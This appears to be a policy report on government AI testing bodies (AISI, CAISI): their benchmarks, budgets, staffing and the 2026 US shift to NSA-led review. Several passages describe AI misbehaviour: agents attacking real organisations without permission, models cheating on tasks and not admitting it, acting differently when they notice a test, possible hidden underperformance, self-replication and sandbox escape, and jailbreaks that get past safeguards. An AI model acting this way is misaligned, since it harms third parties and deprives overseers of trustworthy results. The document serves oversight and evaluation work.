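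Unlike these tests, uplift studies measure how well people do with a model's help. In one, AISI asked people without scientific training to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable one were 4.7 times as high for people with a model as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 54% of the model group did, not 94%.

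AISI has also run studies in which novices did laboratory work. With a model's help, some succeeded at hard tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. These studies come closer to the real danger than any quiz, but the heavier users may have succeeded because they were more determined. AISI had not yet published the results in full, so readers could not judge the size of the effect.

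A member of the public would also need to get past the model's safeguards. AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. A specialist needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one system, and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

In 2026 AISI also turned to specialised biological tools, such as models of proteins. Access controls on these tools work only if people can't easily rebuild the tools themselves, so AISI tested whether coding agents could recreate published tools from limited information. In a separate study, it found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though one that may not survive further training.

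CAISI has worked on chemistry with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. They announced the partnership in February 2025, and its first benchmark, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026. Its 600 questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, were chosen by experts and checked by PhD-level reviewers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the roughly 30 models tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best was about 67% accurate.

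DualChem covers realistic questions that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous.

Scale says it wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, though DualChem is a set of questions, not an uplift study. Its more useful feature may be that Scale kept the questions private, as AISI had done with most of its early hacking tasks. NIST has taken a similar approach with its AI Technology Evaluation, a platform it unveiled in July 2026. The platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

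### Loss of control: autonomy and AI research

AISI tests models for the skills they would need to escape, because evaluators can't wait until one does. RepliBench is a set of 20 tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers. They cover four stages: obtaining the model's own weights, obtaining computing power, copying itself onto the new machines and keeping the copy running. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

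By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60% on the 11 tests that AISI used to compare models over time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at the later stages of an escape. The tasks are simplified, and a real escape would require every stage to work without anyone noticing. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of the four stages would complete all of them about 13% of the time. AISI judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

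AI research is a concern because a model that could do it well might help build a more capable successor, which could then do the same (recursive self-improvement). AISI tests models on simplified versions of this work and on the software skills it depends on. A model that does well on its software tasks, which are well defined, could take over much of the routine labour in an AI laboratory. But researchers also have to choose a question and decide whether a surprising result is real, and high scores on well-defined tasks are weak evidence that a model can do either.

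In March 2026 AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which evaluators run it. In April it published an update on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

Some of the most direct evidence came by accident, from the 2026 cyber evaluation that led the AI Security Institute (AISI) to pause its riskiest tests. Staff had run a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models. AISI found that in ten of those runs, or about 8%, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet without permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber safeguards took the other two. The rate could be very different on other tasks, but the models were not in a honeypot, so the behaviour cannot be dismissed as a product of an artificial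 scenario.

### The software behind the tests

AISI's small team could not run so many tests by hand, so it built Inspect, a toolkit it released as open-source software in May 2024. A researcher writes a test once, specifying the tasks, the tools the model may use and the scoring rule. Inspect can then run the test on different models, score the attempts and keep a detailed log of each. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

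Other evaluators, including some government bodies, have adopted Inspect. METR built its own platform on top of it. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, gave up its in-house system after a three-month trial, partly because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build.

Inspect is only one part of what an evaluator needs. In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide that other organisations can use to build a testing platform, with links to the code where AISI has released it. The guide divides the work into five layers:

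- **Evaluate** covers the writing, running and scoring of tests.
- **Isolate** covers containment, which should be stricter for more dangerous work.
- **Connect** sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that the organisation can control costs and keep records.
- **Run** is the researcher's own working environment, including data and computing.
- **Scale** covers the use of supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models.

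Automation lets staff test a new model without rewriting the tests, and run many attempts at once. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026. Twelve attempts at Zero Energy, at about 15 hours each, add up to roughly 185 hours, too long to run one after another in four days.

People still have to write the tasks and find out what happened in the runs. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a paper by AISI researchers, explains that two models with the same success rate may behave very differently, for example if one is more likely to misreport its progress, and that a bug in the test software can distort a score. AISI has built tools to help staff search the transcripts, since a long run produces too much text for anyone to read.

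### Illustration: how many failures are enough?

A model that fails in all ten independent attacks on a simulated network could still be fairly dangerous. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts would still fail all ten 35% of the time.

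With more runs, the bound falls to roughly three divided by the number of runs, so getting it below 1% takes about 300 runs. The table is based on a cost of $85 per full run, as in AISI's tests of the Opus models, and an assumed length of 15 hours per run.

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound | Cost | Time, one run after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $850 | 6 days |
| 30 | 9.5% | $2,550 | 19 days |
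| 100 | 3.0% | $8,500 | 63 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | $25,500 | 188 days |

An evaluator with 50 isolated copies of the network could finish the 300 runs in just under four days, if the developer's servers could handle 50 agents at once. The cost is modest for one model and one network, but testing five models on ten networks would take 15,000 runs and cost almost $1.3 million.

A bound as strict as 1% is useful because attackers can also try repeatedly. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, provided nobody stops the attacker first. AISI has released a tool called optstop that saves computing by ending runs where the estimate is precise or stable and continuing where it is uncertain. Even 300 failures bound the success rate only for the set-up the evaluators used.

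### Saturated tests, weak elicitation and models that recognise a test

A test is saturated when models score too highly for it to distinguish between them. AISI's hardest puzzles are now saturated. Only six puzzles take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per puzzle when it calculates time horizons, because without that limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate one. AISI accepts that the limit understates these models' ability, but keeps it so that results stay comparable over time. Comparability is useful for measuring a trend, but it is a poor reason to keep the limit when someone has to decide how dangerous a particular model is.

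AISI relies on harder ranges for that decision, and it plans to add active defenders. But new ranges can become outdated quickly. After the models solved Zero Energy on first use, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Constantin also reports that AISI considered the result consistent with OpenAI's view that both models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. So a saturated test can still support a serious warning, but it can't measure how much further a model could go, and a replacement may take months to build.

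Elicitation is a harder problem. In its Trends Report, AISI acknowledged that it often could not train models further, did not give them as much computing power as they could use, and did not always build special scaffolds. When staff spent two weeks improving one agent's tools and instructions, its score on hacking tasks rose by almost ten percentage points. Their best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an ordinary one needed.

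Larger computing budgets also raised success rates, by up to 25% on seven benchmarks, The Decoder reported. The AI Security Institute defends its earlier limits, saying they kept tests affordable and comparable, and that extra computing rarely changed the results until recently because models got stuck. It now allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

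Cheating can inflate scores. The AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any action outside a task's permitted scope as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. All the models it checked tried to cheat. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and more capable models did not clearly cheat more often. Because the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, AISI's remedy is to monitor the runs.

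A model that recognises a test might also hide an ability or behave unusually well. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model reasoning about deliberately doing badly, but in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently. Models can also underperform subtly when instructed to, so a transcript with no sign of underperformance doesn't prove that the model did its best.

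AISI has tried two kinds of detector for deliberate underperformance, one that reads a model's answers and written reasoning, and one that examines activity inside the model. With small models, the detector that examines internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while the one that reads the model's output became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both lost accuracy with a larger model on a more complex task, possibly because honest mistakes resemble deliberate ones. The AISI team acknowledges that models may be underperforming in ways its monitors can't detect.

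So far, this objection is fairly weak for hacking, because a model that solves the hardest range on every attempt can't be hiding much of that skill. It matters more where scores are still low, as in the later stages of self-replication, and most in tests of how a model tends to behave.

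## What expansion costs and how long it takes (2025 and 2026)

Harder tests, longer runs and closer monitoring need money and people, and CAISI has had little of either. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026 (which began in October 2025), the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Two policy organisations have estimated what an adequate centre would cost. Their totals differ widely, mainly because only one includes a highly secure computing facility.

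### Two estimates of an enlarged CAISI

The larger estimate comes from the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes a "CAISI+" that would cost $155-275 million to set up and $67-155 million a year to run. CAISI+ would test models, do its own safety research and warn the president directly of AI emergencies. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a facility secure enough to hold a developer's unreleased model.

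In May 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of the work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives to CAISI. A "limited" centre would need $26 million a year. It could run basic tests for the main weapons and hacking dangers, but could do little with industry or the intelligence agencies. An "equipped" centre, able to do everything in the plan, would need up to $84 million.

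The Institute divides the equipped centre's work into four parts:

- recruiting AI experts ($3.5 million)
- developing tests and standards ($24.6 million)
- monitoring AI progress and running the tests ($13.7 million)
- sharing results and working with industry and foreign governments ($10.2 million)

These come to $52.0 million, $32 million short of the total. The Institute calculates the rest using ratios. It allows one support worker for every six to ten technical staff and adds 10% to staff costs for overhead. It then adds 10% of the new sum for contracts and 8% for computing.

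| $ million a year | One support worker per ten | One per six |
|---|---|---|
| Four parts of the work | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Support staff | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Overhead | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Contracts | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Computing | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Total | about 74 | about 79 |

That still leaves $5 million to $10 million unexplained. The total would reach $84 million with about one support worker for every four technical staff, so the Institute may have allowed for more managers and administrators than its ratio implies.

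The two estimates roughly agree on staff. The Institute assumes each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $52 million would pay for about 149 people. At the same rate, the technical staff of CAISI+ would cost $28-53 million, less than half of its running costs. The rest would have to cover support staff, computing, security and research.

The Institute's cost estimate has no line item for a secure facility. The roughly $5 million it includes for computing would cover almost 60,000 attempts at a cyber range at $85 each, which is plenty for testing models over the internet, but it would not pay for a protected building. The Institute also expects the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security to help build the chemical, biological and nuclear tests, so their budgets would cover some of the cost.

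The estimate for the tests themselves is probably too low. The Institute assumes that a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so its builders can move on to other work. AISI's experience suggests that tests can become outdated much sooner. Its Zero Energy range took five months to build, and OpenAI's models solved it on first use. If hacking tests keep becoming outdated that fast, many of the builders will have to stay to replace them.

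The Institute also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its evaluators the same share of the government budget as Britain does. This is a weak argument for a bigger budget, because a test costs the same whatever the size of the government that runs it.

### The money on offer

Congress's agreement for fiscal 2026 set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI work and a maximum of $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Some accounts therefore put its budget at $15 million and others at $10 million. Because the loan is one-off, it is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

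For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $27 million, including $16 million for rapid testing of new models, evaluations of Chinese systems and tracking of AI progress. That would roughly pay for the Institute's limited centre. Officials drew up the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose hacking ability alarmed Washington that spring. The same budget would cut NIST's funding and take about $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). CISA lent hacking experts for the joint test of o1 in 2024, so CAISI could lose help it doesn't pay for.

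In Congress, one committee authorises a programme and another provides the money. The main authorising bill is H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). It would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, which is less than the administration requested. The committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. The committee's chairman also favoured more than $20 million and promised to settle the figure later.

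Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed a broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would give CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but it would also give CAISI the new job of licensing private auditors for AI companies. Democrats and campaign groups object that the bill would override state AI laws, so CAISI can't count on this money.

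| Proposal | Amount for CAISI per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | up to $10 million | enacted |
| Administration's fiscal 2027 request | $27 million | request to Congress |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | approved by a House committee |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | withdrawn |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million on average | draft |

Even if H.R. 9363 became law, CAISI would still need an appropriation. *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026), which the House Appropriations Committee released on 13 May, reports that the committee passed its fiscal 2027 bill for the Commerce Department by 32 votes to 28. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its own bill until 12 November. A summary by that committee's Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*,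 lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate figure for CAISI.

Congress had still not settled fiscal 2027 spending in early December. The government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws normally hold agencies to the previous year's spending and stop them from starting new programmes.

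The administration could act sooner by moving money within NIST. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 70% of the agency's $1.1 billion laboratory account is flexible. Raising CAISI's funding from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of the flexible money, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories.

### Staffing limits

CAISI is small, and its budget roughly limits how many people it can employ. At $350,000 per employee, $10 million pays for at most 28 people and $15 million for at most 42, with nothing left for computing. The equipped centre would need at least three and a half times as many people.

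Few people can both build a demanding AI test and judge its result, and AI companies want to hire the same people. The top rate on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a second memo from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that people who have just finished a PhD often earn twice the federal cap at an AI company, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. Those multiples come to roughly $390,000 and $980,000. Some senior researchers also own shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them.

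H.R. 9363 would let CAISI hire up to 15 scientists and engineers outside the normal hiring rules. Their basic pay could be as high as the vice president's salary, roughly $290,000, still well below what a new PhD can earn in industry. The bill also allows ordinary appointments, so CAISI's total staff could exceed 15, but 15 is only about a tenth of the staff in the Institute's larger estimate. Obernolte proposed removing the 15-person cap but withdrew that amendment too.

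AISI's early recruitment showed that people join for reasons besides money. The Federation argues that freedom to publish would also draw researchers from companies that keep their work secret. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, so CAISI would struggle to offer that freedom at present.

Federal civil service jobs and security clearances generally require American citizenship, which further reduces the pool of candidates by ruling out many of the foreign researchers at American AI companies. Staff need a clearance to work with classified information about weapons or foreign hackers. Investigators look into each person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and new recruits can do only unclassified work until the investigation is finished.

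Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told Congress in July 2026 that it was difficult to recruit testers who could easily earn more elsewhere. He suggested bringing them in for "tours of duty". Short tours make government work easier to accept, but slow clearances take up part of each tour. Assuming a two-year tour and a nine-month clearance, a recruit could do classified work for only 15 months. A centre of 150 people on such tours would also have to replace 75 a year. CAISI has already lost staff and has no permanent director.

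The US Tech Force suggests that federal recruitment can be slow even with political support and permission to hire. The administration launched it in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into government for two-year terms, and by June 2026 it had 10 recruits. The scheme covers the whole government and mostly ordinary technology work, so it is weak evidence of how many people would want to test frontier models.

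### What secure compute involves

For many tests, evaluators can send questions to a model on its developer's servers. They need their own secure computers to study the weights directly without relying on the developer, or to ask questions that contain classified information.

The CAISI+ memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, a modest number compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one version of its Llama model. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, 512 chips would cost about $26 million, roughly a tenth of the memo's upper figure for setting up CAISI+. Most of the money must therefore be for other things, presumably buildings and security.

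The memo calls for Security Level 5 (SL-5), the highest level in a scheme that the research organisation RAND devised for protecting model weights. An SL-5 facility has to withstand attacks by foreign states. The core of the proposed facility would be air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. A developer would probably have to bring the weights in on physical media, and staff would need a controlled way to take results out.

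According to Gladstone AI, a consulting firm that the memo cites, no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough to prevent theft by a determined foreign state. Engineers would therefore have to do new security research before finishing the design. There would also be no completed example on which to base a cost or construction time, so the set-up estimate could be badly wrong.

An SL-5 facility might also go unused if developers won't share their model weights. AI companies refused to give Britain their weights in 2023, and CAISI has no power to demand them. A facility holding several companies' best models would be an even more attractive target than any one company's servers, so developers would have good reason to refuse again.

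The memo recommends borrowing the Energy Department's classified computers in the meantime. According to the memo, CAISI could arrange this within six months. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the same memo, adds that CAISI+ would need secure rooms and computers from the Energy and Defense Departments for some top-secret work, because the Commerce Department cannot originate it. Even a fully built CAISI+ would therefore depend partly on those departments. Borrowers have to fit around the host's own work. They would also need to check containment, since a classified network that keeps intruders out may be less effective at confining a capable AI agent.

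The other option is to test on the developer's premises. The weights stay where they are, and work can start as soon as the company agrees. But this has the same drawbacks AISI met in 2023. The company's employees may be able to watch the tests, and evaluators have to replace classified questions with harmless stand-ins.

The developer's servers are usually good enough for tests of hacking ability, because a cyber range can be demanding without containing secrets. The case for SL-5 is strongest for tests that combine a model's weights with very sensitive data, such as the memo's example of nuclear weapons design.

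### Lead times

Some of the durations below come from published plans and past projects. The assumptions are round figures for working out a schedule.

| Step | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New annual appropriation | more than 8 months | fiscal 2027 request of April 2026, still unsettled in December |
| Moving existing money | up to 6 months | CAISI+ memo |
| Hiring about 20 specialists | 8 months | AISI's growth from June 2023 to February 2024 |
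| Security clearance | 9 months | assumption |
| Access to borrowed classified computers | up to 6 months | CAISI+ memo |
| SL-5 research and procurement, before construction | 12-18 months | CAISI+ memo |
| SL-5 construction and approval | 18 months | assumption |
| Difficult cyber range | 5 months | AISI's Zero Energy |
| Laboratory uplift study | 12 months | assumption |

If officials expand CAISI by first moving money within NIST, they can't hire until the money arrives. In this schedule, each clearance also starts only when the recruit starts work. The three steps therefore run one after another, taking 6 months for the money, 8 for hiring and 9 for clearance, or 23 months in total.

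Other work can go on at the same time. Building a cyber range doesn't usually require a clearance, so the new team could start in month 14 and finish in month 19. A laboratory study that started in month 14 would end in month 26. CAISI would have access to the Energy Department's computers by month 6, long before it had enough cleared people to use them.

| Result | Earliest month | If officials decided in December 2026 |
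|---|---|---|
| New cyber range | 19 | July 2028 |
| Cleared team on borrowed computers | 23 | November 2028 |
| First laboratory study | 26 | February 2029 |
| CAISI's own SL-5 facility | 30 | June 2029 |

On these figures, a centre with all three kinds of test would take at least 26 months to set up with borrowed computers and 30 with its own facility. The SL-5 date also depends on Congress providing at least $155 million within the first year. If Congress left the money out of one annual budget, the facility could open a year later.

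The schedule treats the team as a single group, so the first recruits would be ready earlier than it shows. If officials moved the money in one month instead of six, every date except the SL-5 facility's would come five months sooner. A 15-month clearance process would delay the classified work to month 29.

Using people who already have a clearance would save the most time. The Institute for Progress says other agencies can lend staff to CAISI, sometimes without charge. With experienced people on loan, CAISI could move money in six months, build a range in five months and start classified cyber tests in month 11, a year earlier than with new recruits. The Institute warns that such arrangements could not sustain even the limited centre.

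The CAISI+ memo is more optimistic. It plans to recruit 80 to 150 technical staff between months 12 and 18, which would mean hiring 13 to 25 people a month. AISI added fewer than three technical researchers a month in its first eight months, even with strong support from the prime minister. The memo also schedules SL-5 construction to begin in the same period and full capacity from month 18 onwards, but does not give a construction time.

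H.R. 9363 has much shorter deadlines. The Commerce Department would have to establish the centre within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. The centre would have until day 180 to define which AI systems count as "covered frontier systems". These administrative steps need no new laboratory. The law would expire five years after enactment. If the build-up took 26 months, the centre would have less than three years at full strength, and specialists might hesitate to join a body that could soon close.

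### Whether a large public body should do the work

Buying tests from a contractor avoids much of the federal hiring problem. CAISI and Scale AI produced the chemistry benchmark DualChem under a joint research agreement, and the government chose the subject. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could easily do the same in any field the government wanted. His claim is hard to judge from one benchmark, which appeared 20 months after the partnership began. A second should be quicker, and AISI's five-month project with SpecterOps shows that a contractor can help build a difficult test fast. Fenkell also thought the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself, and it needs its own experts for that.

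Another possibility is a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation that a university, company or non-profit runs for the government under a long-term contract. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos are examples. The Federation's second memo proposes a National AI Laboratory of this kind for the Commerce Department. The laboratory could pay more than the civil service, and its researchers could publish.

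The Federation suggests starting with dozens of staff for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a larger version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per employee, roughly half what the Institute for Progress allows for CAISI. A laboratory that tried to match industry pay would have to be much smaller or cost much more.

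A new laboratory would also be slow to set up. Such centres take 12 to 18 months, and the Commerce Department needed 17 months just to get from its first notice to a contract for its existing cybersecurity centre. Before it can create another, the department must show that no existing organisation meets the need and that its own staff can judge the work, which would be hard to show about its staff if CAISI were weak.

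The national laboratories already have cleared staff and classified computers, which take CAISI the longest to acquire. Much of the laboratories' AI work aims at scientific discovery, so they are better placed to lend facilities and weapons expertise than to take over all model testing.

Private evaluators are strongest at general capability tests. The Institute for Progress thinks industry already does these tests well, and assigns few staff to them in either of its budgets. The Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire licensed private auditors, who would report to CAISI. This would save public money, but auditors paid by the developers they audit have a reason to be lenient, and CAISI would need enough expertise to notice if they were. Private firms also generally lack access to classified information about threats.

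Each alternative can supply something CAISI lacks, but all of them need a competent government team to choose the tests, check the results and handle the secrets. That need supports a centre closer to the Institute's $84 million version than to today's $10 million one. It does not yet support building all of CAISI+, because contractors can build cyber ranges and the Energy Department can lend classified computers. An SL-5 facility is harder to justify until developers agree to hand over their weights or the law requires them to. The security research for it could start now, because waiting until the building is needed would delay construction by at least a year.

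## The United States moves to classified review (April to November 2026)

While Congress argued over CAISI's budget, the White House made a different agency the main judge of dangerous models. The shift began with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to take over one of AISI's simulated company networks. Mythos could find software flaws that human specialists had missed for decades and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. In April, under a programme called Glasswing, the company gave the model to 12 American technology and finance firms so they could repair their software before hackers found the same flaws. About 40 more American software companies joined later.

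Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, led the government's response, largely because such a model could help criminals attack the financial system. Foreign governments and companies wanted access too. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and then learnt that Anthropic had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the longer list damaged the security agencies' trust in the company.

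### The May agreements

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April but lost the job after four days, and Chris Fall took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the first since OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. It also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit its new mandate. The agreements provide for tests before and after release, including in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies give feedback through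 the TRAINS Taskforce.

NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That is a lot for such a small team, but the figure appears to combine tests before and after release. NIST did not disclose how long the testers had or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

By the following Monday, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website and its link led to an error message, according to a Reuters report in ARY News (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). A source told Axios that CAISI's staff were instructed to take the page down and were given no explanation (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026).

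The administration was then sharply divided over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models, as Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*. President Trump was due to sign an order on AI security in May but rejected the text hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

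### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The process in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold on it. NIST and White House officials advise them.
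2. The NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify.
4. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

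Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to build the benchmark and design the voluntary part of the process. AISI and its contractor needed five months for one difficult cyber range, so the agencies probably had to rely on tests they already had.

The 30 days are a maximum, and the version that Trump rejected in May would have allowed 90. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser and the main opponent of the longer period, called the shorter one a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. A month is enough to run existing hacking tests many times if evaluators run them in parallel. But it leaves little time to fix a serious fault and test the fix, and a company that has planned its launch around the 30 days will be reluctant to wait longer.

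Developers choose whether to hand over a model, but the NSA can label it without their consent, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, has pointed out. Developers can't easily contest the label, since officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The order attaches no penalty to the label.

The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models. This does not guarantee that the government will never block a model, because the restriction applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws.

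CAISI has little formal role in the process. Its parent agency, NIST, helps design the benchmark, but the Commerce Department is not among the officials the NSA's director must consult when designating a model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* links this to officials who wanted the security agencies to control national security work on AI. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

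The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or one likely to escape human control, would not qualify as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI can still test for such dangers under its own agreements, but the order gives developers no new reason to submit to those tests.

The order also provides no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service notes that the order does not specify who will do the technical part of the benchmarking. To help with staffing, the order expands the cybersecurity branch of the US Tech Force, which was recruiting slowly. The Service also warns that the government will gather sensitive details of many companies' models in one place, which would attract hackers.

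### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government used a compulsory power. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify software flaws, and Amazon reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they referred him to Bessent.

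The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable or Mythos, even inside the United States. The rule applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

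Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick acted at Trump's direction and told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the aim was to take the models offline. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Bessent, Sacks and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The Commerce Department held the legal power, but its own AI testing centre, CAISI, had only a marginal role.

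The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Officials maintained that it unlocked serious hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that Amodei had refused to withdraw the model and that the administration had then acted reluctantly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, and every one it tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the single demonstration attack in Amazon's report.

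Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside security experts made a similar argument in an open letter. The case for suspending Fable because of this jailbreak was therefore weak. A better argument for officials was that if Amazon could get round the safeguards within two days of the launch, a skilled attacker with more time might find something worse.

Anthropic reported that in the weeks before launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. CAISI also seems to have tested the model itself days before the suspension, and Fall attended technical meetings afterwards. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the decision; Jassy's call evidently had more.

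CAISI's role grew once Anthropic began repairing the model. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes, and that agency heads then gradually gave their approval. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. A new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

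Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards that the government had treated as grounds for a ban. Anthropic's account is the only source for CAISI's opinion, because CAISI did not publish it.

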